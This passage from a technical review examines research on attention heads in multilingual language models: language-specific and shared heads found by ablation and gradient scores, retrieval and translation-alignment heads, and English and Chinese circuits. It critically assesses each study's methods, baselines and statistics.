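| | Rise in loss when removed, by passage | Ablation score | Gradient score | LAHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head D | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Head E | 0.10, −0.10, 0.10, −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
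| Head F | −0.05, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

LAHIS correctly ranks the harmful head F last. But it ranks head E above head D, even though head E makes no difference on average, because it counts the passages where head E does harm as zero instead of subtracting the harm. LAHIS therefore favours heads with large effects in both directions, and a high score needs a real ablation to confirm it. Averaging the slopes with their signs would have estimated the ablation score directly.

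### Shared heads and each language's own heads

To find shared heads, Liu and colleagues took the highest-scoring heads for each language and kept those that appeared in every language's list. In Aya-23-8B they took the top 4 percent, or about 41 heads per language, and about 1 percent of all heads were shared. In Llama-3.2-3B they took the top 19 percent, or about 128 heads per language, and about 5 percent of all heads were shared. If the heads for each of ten languages had been chosen at random, essentially none would have been common to all ten.

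They then switched off the shared heads and had the models summarise 500 BBC articles per language from the XL-Sum dataset. They scored the summaries with BERTScore, which measures the similarity between a text and a reference using word vectors from an encoder. In Aya-23-8B, the average score over seven languages fell by 12.3 points, from 78.5 to 66.2, while switching off the same number of random heads lowered it by 0.8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average fell from 66.3 to 49.6. The paper's text gives this drop as 19.2 points, but its scores for the individual languages imply 16.7. Some of the output was repetitive or nonsensical.

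In Aya-23-8B, the Indonesian score fell by 20.4 points and the Hindi score by only 1.7, although all these heads ranked in the top 4 percent for Hindi. Perhaps Hindi summaries depend less on these heads than Hindi Wikipedia text does, or BERTScore is less sensitive to bad Hindi.

Liu and colleagues define a language's specific heads as its top 2 percent, minus the shared ones, so a head can qualify without scoring low in other languages. A head in Aya-23-8B that ranked 15th for nine languages and 45th for the tenth would narrowly miss the shared group and count as language-specific for each of the nine. The rule is stricter in Llama-3.2-3B because the cut-off for shared heads is wider. There, a head has to rank below about 128th in at least one language to count as specific to another. "Language-specific" therefore means something slightly different in the two models. Counting the heads that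 appear on several languages' lists would show how much this matters.

### How far the damage stays in one language

Liu and colleagues switched off each language's own heads together and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text in that language. The rise in loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity after removal divided by the perplexity before. For Chinese in Aya-23-8B, that is $\ln(14.1/8.66) \approx 0.49$. The table shows a selection of results, and its last column gives the rise in loss from removing the same number of random heads.

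| Model | Language | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise in loss | Rise, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | English | 8.18 | 9.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| | Chinese | 8.66 | 14.1 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| | Spanish | 4.22 | 6.60 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| | Hindi | 2.89 | 4.08 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| | Greek | 6.66 | 8.04 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | English | 8.36 | 10.01 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| | German | 6.26 | 9.04 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
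| | Indonesian | 2.98 | 6.47 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B | English | 5.08 | 5.73 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| | Thai | 4.35 | 7.70 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| | Greek | 2.73 | 3.41 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

In all three models, removing a language's own heads hurt performance in that language more than removing random heads, usually by a factor of ten or more. LAHIS therefore finds heads that matter. The effect of a single head seems modest. The Chinese list has at most about 20 heads, so if their effects add up, removing each one raises the loss by a few hundredths.

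English lost the least in every model, possibly because the heads it relies on most are shared with other languages and therefore left out of the lists. English may also depend on more heads, so the remaining ones can make up for those removed. Neither explanation helps much in judging how specific the Chinese heads are to Chinese, since the table only shows what each language loses when its own heads are removed.

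Liu and colleagues measured perplexity in each language after removing each language's heads in turn. Their heatmap shows the increases, with one row for each set of removed heads and one column for each test language. The cells on the diagonal, where the two languages match, are consistently the darkest. Liu and colleagues conclude that perplexity in almost every language rises most when that language's own heads are removed.

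This conclusion rests on comparing cells within a column, and the selection rule makes that result likely even without much specialisation. The Chinese heads were selected for their high scores on Chinese text, so removing them should hurt Chinese more than removing the Greek or Hindi heads does. Removing them could still hurt Japanese almost as much as Chinese. Comparing cells within a row shows whether the damage stays in one language, because the row gives the effect of removing the Chinese heads on Chinese and on the other nine languages.

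The matrix's colours show increases in perplexity, which are a poor measure for comparing languages within a row because they depend on each language's starting value. In Aya-23-8B, the same rise in loss would increase perplexity almost four times as much in Portuguese, which starts at 11.2, as in Hindi, which starts at 2.89. The matrix is therefore good evidence that removing different languages' heads has different effects, but weaker evidence that removing one language's heads leaves the other languages intact.

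Another problem is that both the scoring and the perplexity test use Wikipedia articles, which are not translations of each other across languages. Spanish and Portuguese are closely related and Aya-23-8B supports both well, yet their perplexities are 4.22 and 11.2. Chance should explain little of this gap, because each language has hundreds of thousands of tokens. The Spanish sample probably contains more formulaic text, such as lists or near-identical short articles. If so, some of the "Spanish" heads may be heads for that kind of article, just as different heads mattered for Wikipedia and for stories in GPT-2-XL. Scoring the heads on translated sentences would remove most of this difference between the samples.

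### Conflicting facts in two languages

Liu and colleagues tested the heads in three further experiments on tasks other than predicting Wikipedia text. In the first, the prompt gives Alice one occupation in one language, then a different occupation in another, and ends with an English sentence that the model must complete with her occupation. When Alice is a scientist in the Chinese text and a teacher in the Hindi text, Aya-23-8B chooses "teacher". Raising the gates on the Chinese heads above 1, or setting those on the Hindi heads to 0, changes its answer to "scientist".

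Across the three models, with 450 to 720 prompts per language, the share of answers that followed the first text rose by about 10 percentage points, and the share that followed the second fell by about 12. Liu and colleagues tried gate values of 0, 2, 3 and 5 and reported the setting with the strongest effect, which somewhat exaggerates the effect's size. They don't describe a comparison with random heads for this test.

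Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, ran a related experiment on longer texts and did include random heads. They gave eight models a Wikipedia article in one of five languages and an English article with a planted fact that contradicted it, then asked the same question in either language. The models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. On average, the answer from the non-English article was 55.7 percentage points more common when the question was in that article's language than in English.

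In three open models, Ki and colleagues looked for heads whose contribution to the two answers changed with the language of the question. Switching off the top eight narrowed the gap of about 60 points by 4.8 points on average, while switching off eight random heads narrowed it by 1.3. Fine-tuning small add-on weights reduced the gap to less than 5 points. So a few heads influence which text the model follows, but most of the preference remains without them. Unlike the heads Liu and colleagues found, these respond to whether an article matches the question's language, whatever that language is.

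### Answers in the wrong language

Mistral-7B often summarises non-English articles in English, even when the instruction is in the language of the article. Liu and colleagues switched off some of its English heads, then used an automatic classifier to identify the language of 100 summaries for each article language. They switched off 5 percent of the heads for Spanish and Vietnamese, and 1 percent for Hindi, Japanese and Thai.

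| | Spanish | Vietnamese | Hindi | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right language, full model | 67% | 35% | 74% | 99% | 78% |
| Right language, English heads off | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BERTScore, full model | 57.4 | 50.2 | 70.2 | 81.5 | 59.0 |
| BERTScore, English heads off | 71.7 | 80.3 | 85.6 | 81.5 | 69.1 |

The effect on language is far too large to be noise, although even 100 correct summaries out of 100 would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 percent. The better scores do not mean that the model got better at summarising, because an English summary scores badly against a Vietnamese reference. In Japanese, where the language was already right, the score did not change. This supports the same conclusion and is also evidence that the model can write Japanese summaries without these heads.

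The role of the English heads is less clear. They may be necessary for writing English, or they may push the model towards English when it chooses a language. The experiment compares the full model only with the model without English heads. Removing the same number of random heads, or of Spanish heads, would show whether the result depends on removing English heads in particular.

A small correction may also be enough to keep the model in the right language. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) finds that when Qwen3-8B slips into the wrong language, a token in the right language is among its three most probable choices in 99.29 percent of cases. A filter that blocks tokens from unwanted languages can therefore correct such slips without changing the heads. Qwen3-8B's slips occur within a text, whereas Mistral wrote whole summaries in English, but in both cases a model can fail to choose the right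 language even though it is able to write in it.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, found heads that carry the choice of language and are the same for several languages. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, to name a coloured shape in English, German, French or Chinese. Then they replaced the output of 16 of the model's 1,152 heads with those heads' output from a run in which the question was in another language. In 95.3 percent of cases, the model still named the right shape, but in the other language. Replacing the output of 16 random heads never changed the language.

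With the 16 heads switched off, the model answered 99.6 percent of German questions and 88.4 percent of French questions in English, but still answered Chinese questions in Chinese. Without a signal from these heads, the model seems to default to English or Chinese. The heads resemble the output-language heads that Lasnier and colleagues found in translation. By contrast, removing Mistral's English heads makes English output less common, so they are probably not heads of this type and may instead support the English default itself.

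### Training 14 to 20 gates

In the last experiment, Liu and colleagues trained only the gates on each language's top 2 percent of heads, which amounts to 14 to 20 numbers per model. Training on 200 questions from XQuAD, a reading comprehension test in several languages, took about 30 seconds. They tested the models on 800 other questions and compared the results with those from training the same number of randomly chosen gates.

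| Average accuracy, five languages | Full model | Random gates trained | Top gates trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 55.3 | 56.2 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.0 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5 | 25.2 | 29.0 |

The top gates gained about 5 points on average over the full models and 4 over random gates. Results for single languages are less reliable. For Vietnamese in Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, the top gates beat random gates by 0.75 points, or six questions.

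This experiment does not test language specificity, because it includes the shared heads. The largest gain was in English, where Mistral's score rose from 44.9 to 60.1 percent. Random gates also raised that score, to 52.8 percent, so part of the improvement probably comes from learning what kind of answer the test expects. Training the gates on Greek heads for Vietnamese questions would be a more informative baseline. If that worked as well as using Vietnamese heads, the gains would come from the heads' general importance, which LAHIS also measures.

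### Language, script or amount of training text

Hindi, Korean, Thai and Greek each have a script that no other language in these experiments uses, so the experiments can't distinguish a head that responds to Devanagari letters from a head for Hindi. The Latin-script languages offer a partial check. If script were the whole explanation, removing the Indonesian heads should harm performance on Spanish text about as much as removing the Spanish heads. The dark diagonal for almost every language is evidence against that explanation, but it does not show how much of the damage to Hindi or Greek is due to script.

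Romanised text spells a language in Latin letters, so researchers can change the script and keep the language. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) used it to find heads that control which script a model writes. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts in romanised Hindi and replaced the output of five late heads with their output on the same prompts in Devanagari. Doing this at every generated token made the model write Devanagari for all the prompts. Replacing the output of only the top three heads mostly failed, and doing so for five random heads had no effect.

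The script heads that Gurgurov and colleagues identified using Hindi or Arabic are shared across many languages: they also switched the script in most of five others, including Russian, Greek and Japanese. Switching off the top ten heads changed the output to Latin letters in only 20 percent of cases, so other parts of the model can also produce the native script.

Such heads could easily end up on the lists of Liu and colleagues. They would help the model predict Hindi, Korean and Greek text but probably not English or Spanish, so they would be left out of the shared group and could count as language-specific for every language with a non-Latin script. They may make up only a small part of the lists, though, because the script heads are in layers 20 to 30, whereas the heads with high LAHIS scores are mostly in the lower layers.

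Outside the attention heads, the evidence on the role of script is mixed. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied feed-forward neurons that respond mainly to one language. For most languages, fewer than 30 percent of all the neurons they found with native-script or romanised text were found with both. Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect on which neurons they found. But the romanised text also shared almost no such neurons with English, so the Latin alphabet alone did not make the model treat Hindi like English.

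*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared Serbian sentences in Latin and Cyrillic letters in five Gemma models, using features that a separate network extracts from the models' activations. The same sentence in the two scripts shared 58 percent of its active features, while unrelated sentences shared 28 percent. Changing the script altered the features slightly less than paraphrasing within one script did. The overlap between scripts grew with model size, from 50 percent in the smallest model to 65 percent in the largest.

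The two results conflict less than they appear to. Verma and colleagues selected the neurons most specific to one language, which are the most likely to depend on its script, while Karne counted every active feature, including those that represent meaning. Serbian is also common in both scripts, whereas automatically romanised Hindi or Chinese with accent marks is rare in training text. The search for language-specific heads is closer to Verma and colleagues' method because it also selects components by language, so those heads may well depend on script too. Computing LAHIS on the same Hindi sentences in Devanagari and in romanised form would test this directly.

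The amount of training text in a language may also affect which layers contain its heads. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports that the highest-scoring heads in Llama-3.1-8B are in roughly layers 12 to 20 for high- and medium-resource languages, and in layers 28 to 31 for low-resource languages. The first group includes English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Thai, so a common script cannot explain why their heads are in the same layers.

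*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) finds that most languages in the models it examines share the heads that set the output language, but French relies on them less and seems to have some of its own. The paper suggests this is because the models' training text contained an unusually large share of French. That explanation is reasonable, but it is a guess because it rests on only one language.

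Removing a language's own heads from Aya-23-8B did the least damage to English and Greek and the most to Chinese and Spanish, which are both well-resourced. The amount of training text does not explain these differences in any simple way, since English and Greek are probably near opposite ends of the range.

### One head at a time in English and Hindi

Naufil switched off heads one at a time, instead of using gradient estimates, in a version of Aya-23-8B with its weights rounded to 4 bits. The experiment covered 384 heads, 32 in each of 12 layers. With each head off, the model answered the same 500 reading questions in English and Hindi, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether each answer matched the correct one. Because the questions are translations of each other, differences in content between the languages cannot explain the results, as they might with Wikipedia text.

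Two heatmaps show how removing each head changed the score. Naufil uses them to sort the heads into those that affect only English, only Hindi, both or neither. A head counts as affecting a language whether its removal raises or lowers the score. The published lists include 31 English-only heads and 12 that affect neither language, but the other two lists are incomplete.

With this method, noise can look like specialisation. If removing a head changes 25 of the 500 answers, each equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong, the net change in accuracy has a standard error of 1 percentage point. Among 384 heads with no real effect, the largest gain and the largest loss would each be about 3 points.

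The lists allow a rough estimate of the actual noise. If "no effect" means exactly the same score as the full model, then removing a head left the Hindi score unchanged for 43 of the 384 heads. Random changes would produce about 43 such heads if each removal altered 13 Hindi answers on average. The standard error would then be 0.7 points, and the largest chance effects would be about 2 points. All four of Naufil's groups would appear even if every change were random, because some scores would stay the same by chance in one language or both.

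One of the examples shows this kind of cancellation. Naufil lists the first head of layer 21 as affecting only Hindi, but removing it also corrects a wrong answer to an English question about a treaty. The English score must have stayed the same because another answer got worse. In a second example, removing any one of eight heads turns the same right answer into the same wrong one. The model was probably so close to undecided on that question that almost any disturbance could change its answer. The rounded weights and the judge's inconsistency may add to the noise.

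The heatmaps can therefore supply candidate heads for a second test, but they do not establish that any particular head is specific to English or Hindi. A stronger experiment would select the heads with the largest gap between the two languages on half the questions and check whether the gap persists on the other half. Naufil's practical question was whether one can remove the heads of unwanted languages to make a model smaller. Answering it would also require removing the Hindi heads as a group and then testing the model on English.

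The experiment may also have missed the most relevant heads. Naufil tested only late layers, to finish the project sooner, but most of the heads that Liu and colleagues found important are in lower layers. In another model, Gandikota and colleagues found late-layer heads that set the output language, but the experiment's scoring could miss such heads in Aya-23-8B. The judge's instructions cover only the meaning of an answer, so a correct answer in English to a Hindi question might still have counted as right.

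## Heads that retrieve, translate and inflect

Naufil and Liu et al. both ranked heads by how much worse a model performs without them. Such a ranking can show that a head matters for Hindi, but not what it does there. Other researchers started from a function, such as copying a fact out of a long text, and looked for the heads that perform it in each language. This approach could also help explain why some heads serve only one language, since other languages may not require the same function.

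### Finding one sentence in a long text

In the *needle-in-a-haystack* test, researchers hide a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack) and ask a question that only this sentence answers. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses the test to find *retrieval heads*, which copy the needle into the answer. One of the paper's needles is a tip for visitors to Beijing, who should go for a walk in Chaoyang Park and drink an espresso.

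At each step $t$ of the answer, the model writes a token $y_t$, and a head gives its largest attention weight to some position $j_t$ in the text. The head scores a hit if that position is in the needle and holds the same token. Its retrieval score is the number of hits divided by the needle's length of $N$ tokens:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{50} \mathbb{1}\big[\, j_t \text{ is in the needle and } x_{j_t} = y_t \,\big]$$

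Suppose the needle has 25 tokens, and the model has written "take a walk in Chaoyang" and is about to add "Park". A head puts 40 percent of its attention weight on "Park" in the needle, 30 percent on the marker at the start of the text and the rest elsewhere. Because the largest weight is on the right token, the head's score rises by 1/25, or 0.04. If the start marker had received 45 percent, the score would not have risen. A head that puts its largest weight on the right token for ten of the 25 tokens scores 0.4 in this trial.

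Patel and colleagues ran the test in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. Each language had 600 trials, one for each combination of three needles, 20 text lengths and ten needle positions. The haystacks came from Wikipedia in each language, and Google Translate produced the non-English needles. A head counts as a retrieval head for a language if its average score is at least 0.01. The table shows how many languages the retrieval heads of three models serve.

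| Languages served | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 117 (57.6%) | 84 (45.9%) | 88 (41.5%) |
| Four | 30 (14.8%) | 22 (12.0%) | 23 (10.8%) |
| Three | 8 (3.9%) | 29 (15.8%) | 17 (8.0%) |
| Two | 21 (10.3%) | 26 (14.2%) | 29 (13.7%) |
| Only one | 27 (13.3%) | 22 (12.0%) | 55 (25.9%) |
| Total | 203 | 183 | 212 |

In each model, the heads that serve all five languages are by far the largest group, which chance can't explain. If each language used 203 random heads out of Qwen2.5-7B's 784, all five would share fewer than one head on average.

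Phi-3.5's high share of single-language heads is mostly due to English, which has about 43 exclusive heads, or 20.3 percent of the total. The English-only share is 4.9 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 7.1 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. The other four languages together have only 17 exclusive heads in Qwen2.5-7B, 9 in Llama-3.1-8B and 12 in Phi-3.5, or roughly two to four per language.

The low threshold makes such small numbers unreliable. A head that always picks out one token in one needle, say "Espresso", and misses everything else would average about 0.013 (0.04/3) and pass. If the same head scored only 0.009 in Chinese, where the drink has a different name, it would not count as a retrieval head for Chinese, although the two scores hardly differ.

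The needles also differ in content between languages. In one needle, everyone dislikes a Mr Green partly because he can't "dive a car", presumably a misprint for "drive". The German and Chinese versions refer to driving, while the Swahili and Afrikaans versions refer to diving. The odd ending may be harder for a model to predict, making it depend more on copying. With only three needles, one odd phrase could affect which heads pass.

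Another complication is that a head can score only when the model writes the needle. If Phi-3.5 often fails to find the needle in Swahili, its heads will score low in Swahili no matter where they attend, and some heads that could serve both English and Swahili will look English-only. Comparing the languages only on trials that the model solved in all five languages would reduce this problem.

Patel and colleagues suggest that models share more retrieval heads across languages when they have trained on more non-English text. The proportion of such text doesn't fit this pattern, because Phi-3.5 shares fewer heads than Llama-3.1-8B even though they list its proportion as about 10 percent and Llama's as about 5 percent. The absolute amount does fit, at very roughly 7 to 9 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5-7B, 750 billion for Llama-3.1-8B and 340 billion for Phi-3.5. But three models would match the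 predicted order by chance one time in six. Phi-3.5 is also the smallest of the three and was trained on a lot of synthetic, mainly English text. Size alone doesn't seem to matter much within one family, since the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 have about the same proportions of shared and exclusive heads as the 7-billion-parameter version.

The results also depend on the choice of languages. When Patel and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B with Hindi, Dutch and Arabic in place of Afrikaans, the proportion of heads shared by all languages fell and exclusive heads became more common. The fall is partly automatic, because to count as shared, a head now has to pass in seven languages instead of five. The rise in exclusive heads could mean that Hindi or Arabic has some retrieval heads of its own, but each extra language also gives heads near the threshold another chance to pass by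 luck.

### From an English passage to a German answer

Copying is enough only when the answer is in the same language as the text. In a second test, Patel and colleagues kept the needle and haystack in English and had the model answer in another language. They call the heads that link the two *retrieval-transition heads*. (To find these heads for English answers, they used Chinese texts.) The score is similar to the retrieval score:

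$$T_h = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{50} \mathbb{1}\big[\, j_t \in f^{-1}(y_t) \,\big]$$

Here $f^{-1}(y_t)$ is the set of positions in the needle whose tokens correspond to $y_t$, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the evaluated sequence. For instance, when the model writes the German word "Spaziergang", a head scores a hit if its largest weight is on "walk". The threshold is again 0.01. At 0.1, only 3 to 8 percent of the heads in Qwen2.5-7B would pass.

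Another language model, Qwen3-30B, matches the corresponding tokens. A bilingual annotator checked 50 English-to-Chinese examples and found that only 67 percent of the model's links were correct, although it found almost 90 percent of the links it should have. It often linked the answering model's comments to words in the needle. When GPT-4.1 did the matching instead, 23 of the top 25 heads for Chinese and all 25 for English stayed the same. This agreement is only partly reassuring, since two language models can make the same kinds of mistakes.

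Retrieval heads and retrieval-transition heads overlap much more than chance would predict, although Patel and colleagues describe the overlap as minimal. For each language, the top 25 heads of each type in Qwen2.5-7B have 8 to 10 in common, while two random lists would share fewer than one on average. But the strongest retrieval-transition heads are mostly in the middle layers, while 18 of the top 50 retrieval heads are in the last three layers.

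Retrieval-transition heads rank similarly across output languages. Within each type of head, the rank correlations between languages are typically 0.61 to 0.95. A head that helps the model turn an English passage into German therefore tends to help with Chinese or Swahili too.

### Masking 25 heads

To test how much these heads matter, Patel and colleagues masked the top 25 heads on each language's list, one language at a time. The question, any accompanying text and the answer were all in the same language, so the tasks required no translation. MGSM has 250 arithmetic word problems per language, and the table gives the percentage answered correctly. In MLQA, the model must find an answer in a passage. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

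| Model and masked heads | MGSM, English | Chinese | German | Swahili | MLQA, English | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 33.6 | 31.6 | 27.2 | 6.4 | 17.3 | 18.9 | 16.2 |
| Random | 32.0 | 27.2 | 30.0 | 4.0 | 18.6 | 19.9 | 17.3 |
| Retrieval | 31.2 | 22.8 | 21.2 | 3.6 | 15.1 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Retrieval-transition | 24.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
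| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 73.2 | 62.4 | 59.2 | 48.0 | 39.1 | 49.5 | 36.8 |
| Random | 69.2 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 27.2 | 40.3 | 49.5 | 38.6 |
| Retrieval | 56.0 | 42.0 | 38.8 | 18.8 | 34.1 | 44.3 | 32.5 |
| Retrieval-transition | 3.6 | 5.6 | 15.2 | 2.4 | 21.9 | 38.9 | 34.4 |

Masking 25 retrieval-transition heads, about 2.4 percent of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, nearly destroyed the model's ability to solve the arithmetic problems, even in English. These heads evidently do more than help with output in a foreign language. They also differ from the output-language heads described by Lasnier and colleagues, since removing those heads left Gemma-3-12B writing in English.

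The results for MMLU-ProX, a harder multiple-choice test, vary more between languages. Masking retrieval-transition heads lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 40.6 to 7.1 percent in German and from 33.0 to 3.9 percent in Afrikaans, but only from 44.2 to 32.4 percent in Chinese and from 42.6 to 30.6 percent in English. Masking retrieval heads lowered the German score only to 34.7 percent and the Afrikaans score to 28.5 percent. In Swahili, however, masking retrieval heads did slightly more damage, lowering the score from 22.6 to 14.2 percent, compared with 15.4 percent when retrieval-transition heads were masked. On MGSM, masking retrieval-transition heads lowered the Chinese score by 29 points and the German score by 24, so Chinese does not consistently depend less on these heads than German does.

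The results for question answering are less clear. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking retrieval heads reduced performance more than masking retrieval-transition heads on the German MLQA questions and on the Chinese and German questions in XQuAD, a similar test. In English, masking retrieval-transition heads reduced performance much more on both tests.

The Swahili results for Llama-3.1-8B are especially uncertain. Masking the top 15 retrieval heads left its MGSM score unchanged at 48.0 percent, but masking 15 random heads lowered it to 28.4, and masking 25 random heads lowered it to 27.2. The score seems to depend heavily on which random heads are masked, so a fair baseline would need an average over many random samples.

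Patel and colleagues mask a head by replacing all its attention scores with the same large negative number. Softmax turns equal scores into equal weights, so by their formula a masked head would spread its attention evenly over the text and still add the average of its values to the token's vector. The paper says instead that masking brings the head's weights close to zero. They masked the random heads the same way, so the comparison between types of heads remains useful, but the drops may differ from those caused by switching the heads off.

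Patel and colleagues took the questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly without masking but got wrong with either type of head masked, and used another language model to classify the errors. On the German MMLU-ProX questions, 13 percent of the wrong answers were incoherent with retrieval heads masked, compared with 64 percent with retrieval-transition heads masked. The corresponding figures were 27 and 83 percent in Afrikaans, and 7 and 23 percent in Chinese. Most of the other wrong answers were fluent but had missing or invented facts. A human annotator agreed with the classifying model's label in 39 of 50 cases.

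The retrieval-transition heads seem to help the model keep its text coherent, more so in German and Afrikaans than in Chinese. This doesn't show that the heads on the German list are specific to German, because the lists for different languages are similar and masking the German list might do nearly as much damage in Chinese. Masking each list and testing the model on every language would show how much of the damage is limited to one language.

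### Heads that match words with their translations

A head could help translate between many language pairs by finding the source word that corresponds to each translated word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes an early example in the seventh layer of a 40-layer model. Given the same text in English, French and German, the head attends to the word in an earlier version whose translation comes next. It also copies repeated sequences of random tokens, so the same head can both copy text literally and translate it.

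Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, a different team from the one behind LAHIS, looked for such heads systematically. According to online notes on *Token Alignment Heads*, they had GPT-4o link the tokens of translated sentences to their source tokens and kept only links with a confidence above 0.9. A head's translation score is

$$\mathrm{TS}_h = \frac{g_h}{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of translated tokens with a linked source token, and $g_h$ is the number for which the head's largest weight is on that source token. If 20 tokens in a French translation have links and the head finds the right English token for 7 of them, it scores 0.35. A head fixed on the full stop, which would do well on the confidence score that Kim and colleagues tried, gets almost nothing on this one.

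A head counts as a token alignment head if it scores above 0.1 on average, ten times the threshold Patel and colleagues used. The team found such heads in every model it studied, which ranged from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. They made up less than 8 percent of the heads, and about 3 percent in a version of Mistral-7B. Most were in the middle layers.

These heads are largely the same for different language pairs. According to the notes, the Jaccard similarity between the top 20 heads of two language pairs in Llama-3.1-8B (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one) was above 0.8 in most cases. Lists that share 18 heads have a similarity of 18/22, or 0.82, and lists that share 17 have 17/23, or 0.74, so a value above 0.8 means that at most two heads on each list are missing from the other. Those heads may be specific to one language pair, or they may rank just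 outside the top 20 for the other.

In the worst case, masking the alignment heads lowered translation scores by more than 17 BLEU points, while masking randomly chosen other heads had almost no effect. With the top 30 masked, Llama-3.1-8B copied the English sentence instead of translating it. The model could still find and repeat the source text, but it had lost the ability to convert it into the other language.

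Among other tasks, scores on multilingual versions of two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and ARC, fell by up to about 10 points, but XNLI scores hardly changed. Brinton and colleagues also found that translation and other tasks share heads. Ablating the heads that contribute most to correct translations reduced the models' ability to tell right from wrong answers on a multilingual version of MMLU more than ablating random heads did. It had a smaller effect on their ability to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

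Different methods can find different "translation heads". When Lasnier and colleagues ablated the heads that carry the meaning of a sentence, Gemma-3-12B often repeated the source, much as Llama-3.1-8B did without its alignment heads. Yet their method did not identify the alignment heads of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the different aims of the two methods. A more specific reason could be that they replaced each head's output with its average over many prompts. Averaging over different sentences would remove most of the information that an alignment head passes on about a particular source word.

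*AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) uses alignment heads in a system that translates English speech while the speaker is still talking. For each of German, Italian and Chinese, it uses eight heads of Gemma-4 E4B, chosen by translation score. When these heads attend to words too close to the end of what the speaker has said so far, the system stops and waits for more. With a delay of about two seconds, it scored 28.8 BLEU in German, compared with 22.4 for the organisers' baseline, but only 36.0 in Chinese, compared with 40.9. The baseline differs in other ways, so these scores are only indirect evidence that the heads align words correctly.

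In a sample of 78 prompts, the system's selected heads put only about 17 percent of their attention on the source words and 81 percent on other parts of the prompt. Fuxa and Macháček therefore look for the largest weight among the source words alone. A score that requires the largest weight in the whole prompt would miss a head that reliably finds the right source word but puts even more weight on a start marker.

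### The same sentence in English and Chinese

Retrieval and translation are much the same task in any language, but grammar varies. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared English and Chinese on one task where the two languages work alike and another where they differ.

For the first, they used the kind of sentence that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to". Chinese can express this the same way. BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, assigned the higher probability to the right name in all the English sentences and 95 percent of the Chinese ones.

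Zhang and colleagues estimated each head's contribution to the token vectors and counted the sentences, out of 50, in which that contribution exceeded a threshold. These counts correlated at 0.72 between English and Chinese, but at only 0.48 between the English name task and an English past-tense task. At least in this comparison, which heads were active depended more on the task than on the language. Some of the overlap probably comes from heads that are active on almost any text. Comparing the English name task with an unrelated Chinese task would show how much.

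They also used path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on a contrasting sentence and follows the effect through the model. In both languages, mostly the same heads perform the same three steps. Some detect that "Susan" occurs twice, others steer attention away from Susan, and name mover heads copy the remaining name.

GPT-2 small, trained on English, and CPM, a Chinese model of the same size, went through largely the same steps, with small differences. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the scores of names in general, while CPM has a head that specifically suppresses the repeated name. Separate models trained on different languages can therefore develop similar types of heads. A multilingual model instead uses the same heads for both languages.

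### A past tense that only English marks

The second task was to complete "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" with "walked". In the Chinese version, the verb stays the same. Zhang and colleagues used 62 verbs and switched to Qwen2-0.5B, which is better at Chinese than BLOOM-560M. Qwen2-0.5B ranked the past form above the present form for 97 percent of the English verbs. In Chinese, it ranked the right verb first only 26 percent of the time.

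Two heads in layer 19 had the largest effect on the English answers. Both promote past-tense verbs in general, such as "was" and "were". The layer's fourth head was often active in English but not in Chinese. Three heads in layer 21 promote various forms of the verb itself and words of similar meaning, and these heads matter in both languages.

Zhang and colleagues then switched off each group and measured how the verbs' positions changed in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Without the three verb-copying heads, the correct verb fell an average of 142 places in English and 202 in Chinese. Without the two past-tense heads, the correct English verb hardly moved, but the present-tense form rose an average of 83 places and often became the second choice. So the past-tense heads mainly suppress the wrong form, and the model can usually predict the correct one without them.

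Most of the tense marking seems to happen outside the attention heads. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the feed-forward blocks in the last four layers, the model preferred the right English form only 47 percent of the time, no better than guessing between the two forms. In Chinese, the share of correct first choices fell by less than 2 percentage points, or about one verb. The feed-forward blocks are therefore much better evidence than the two heads of a component the model uses for English but not for Chinese.

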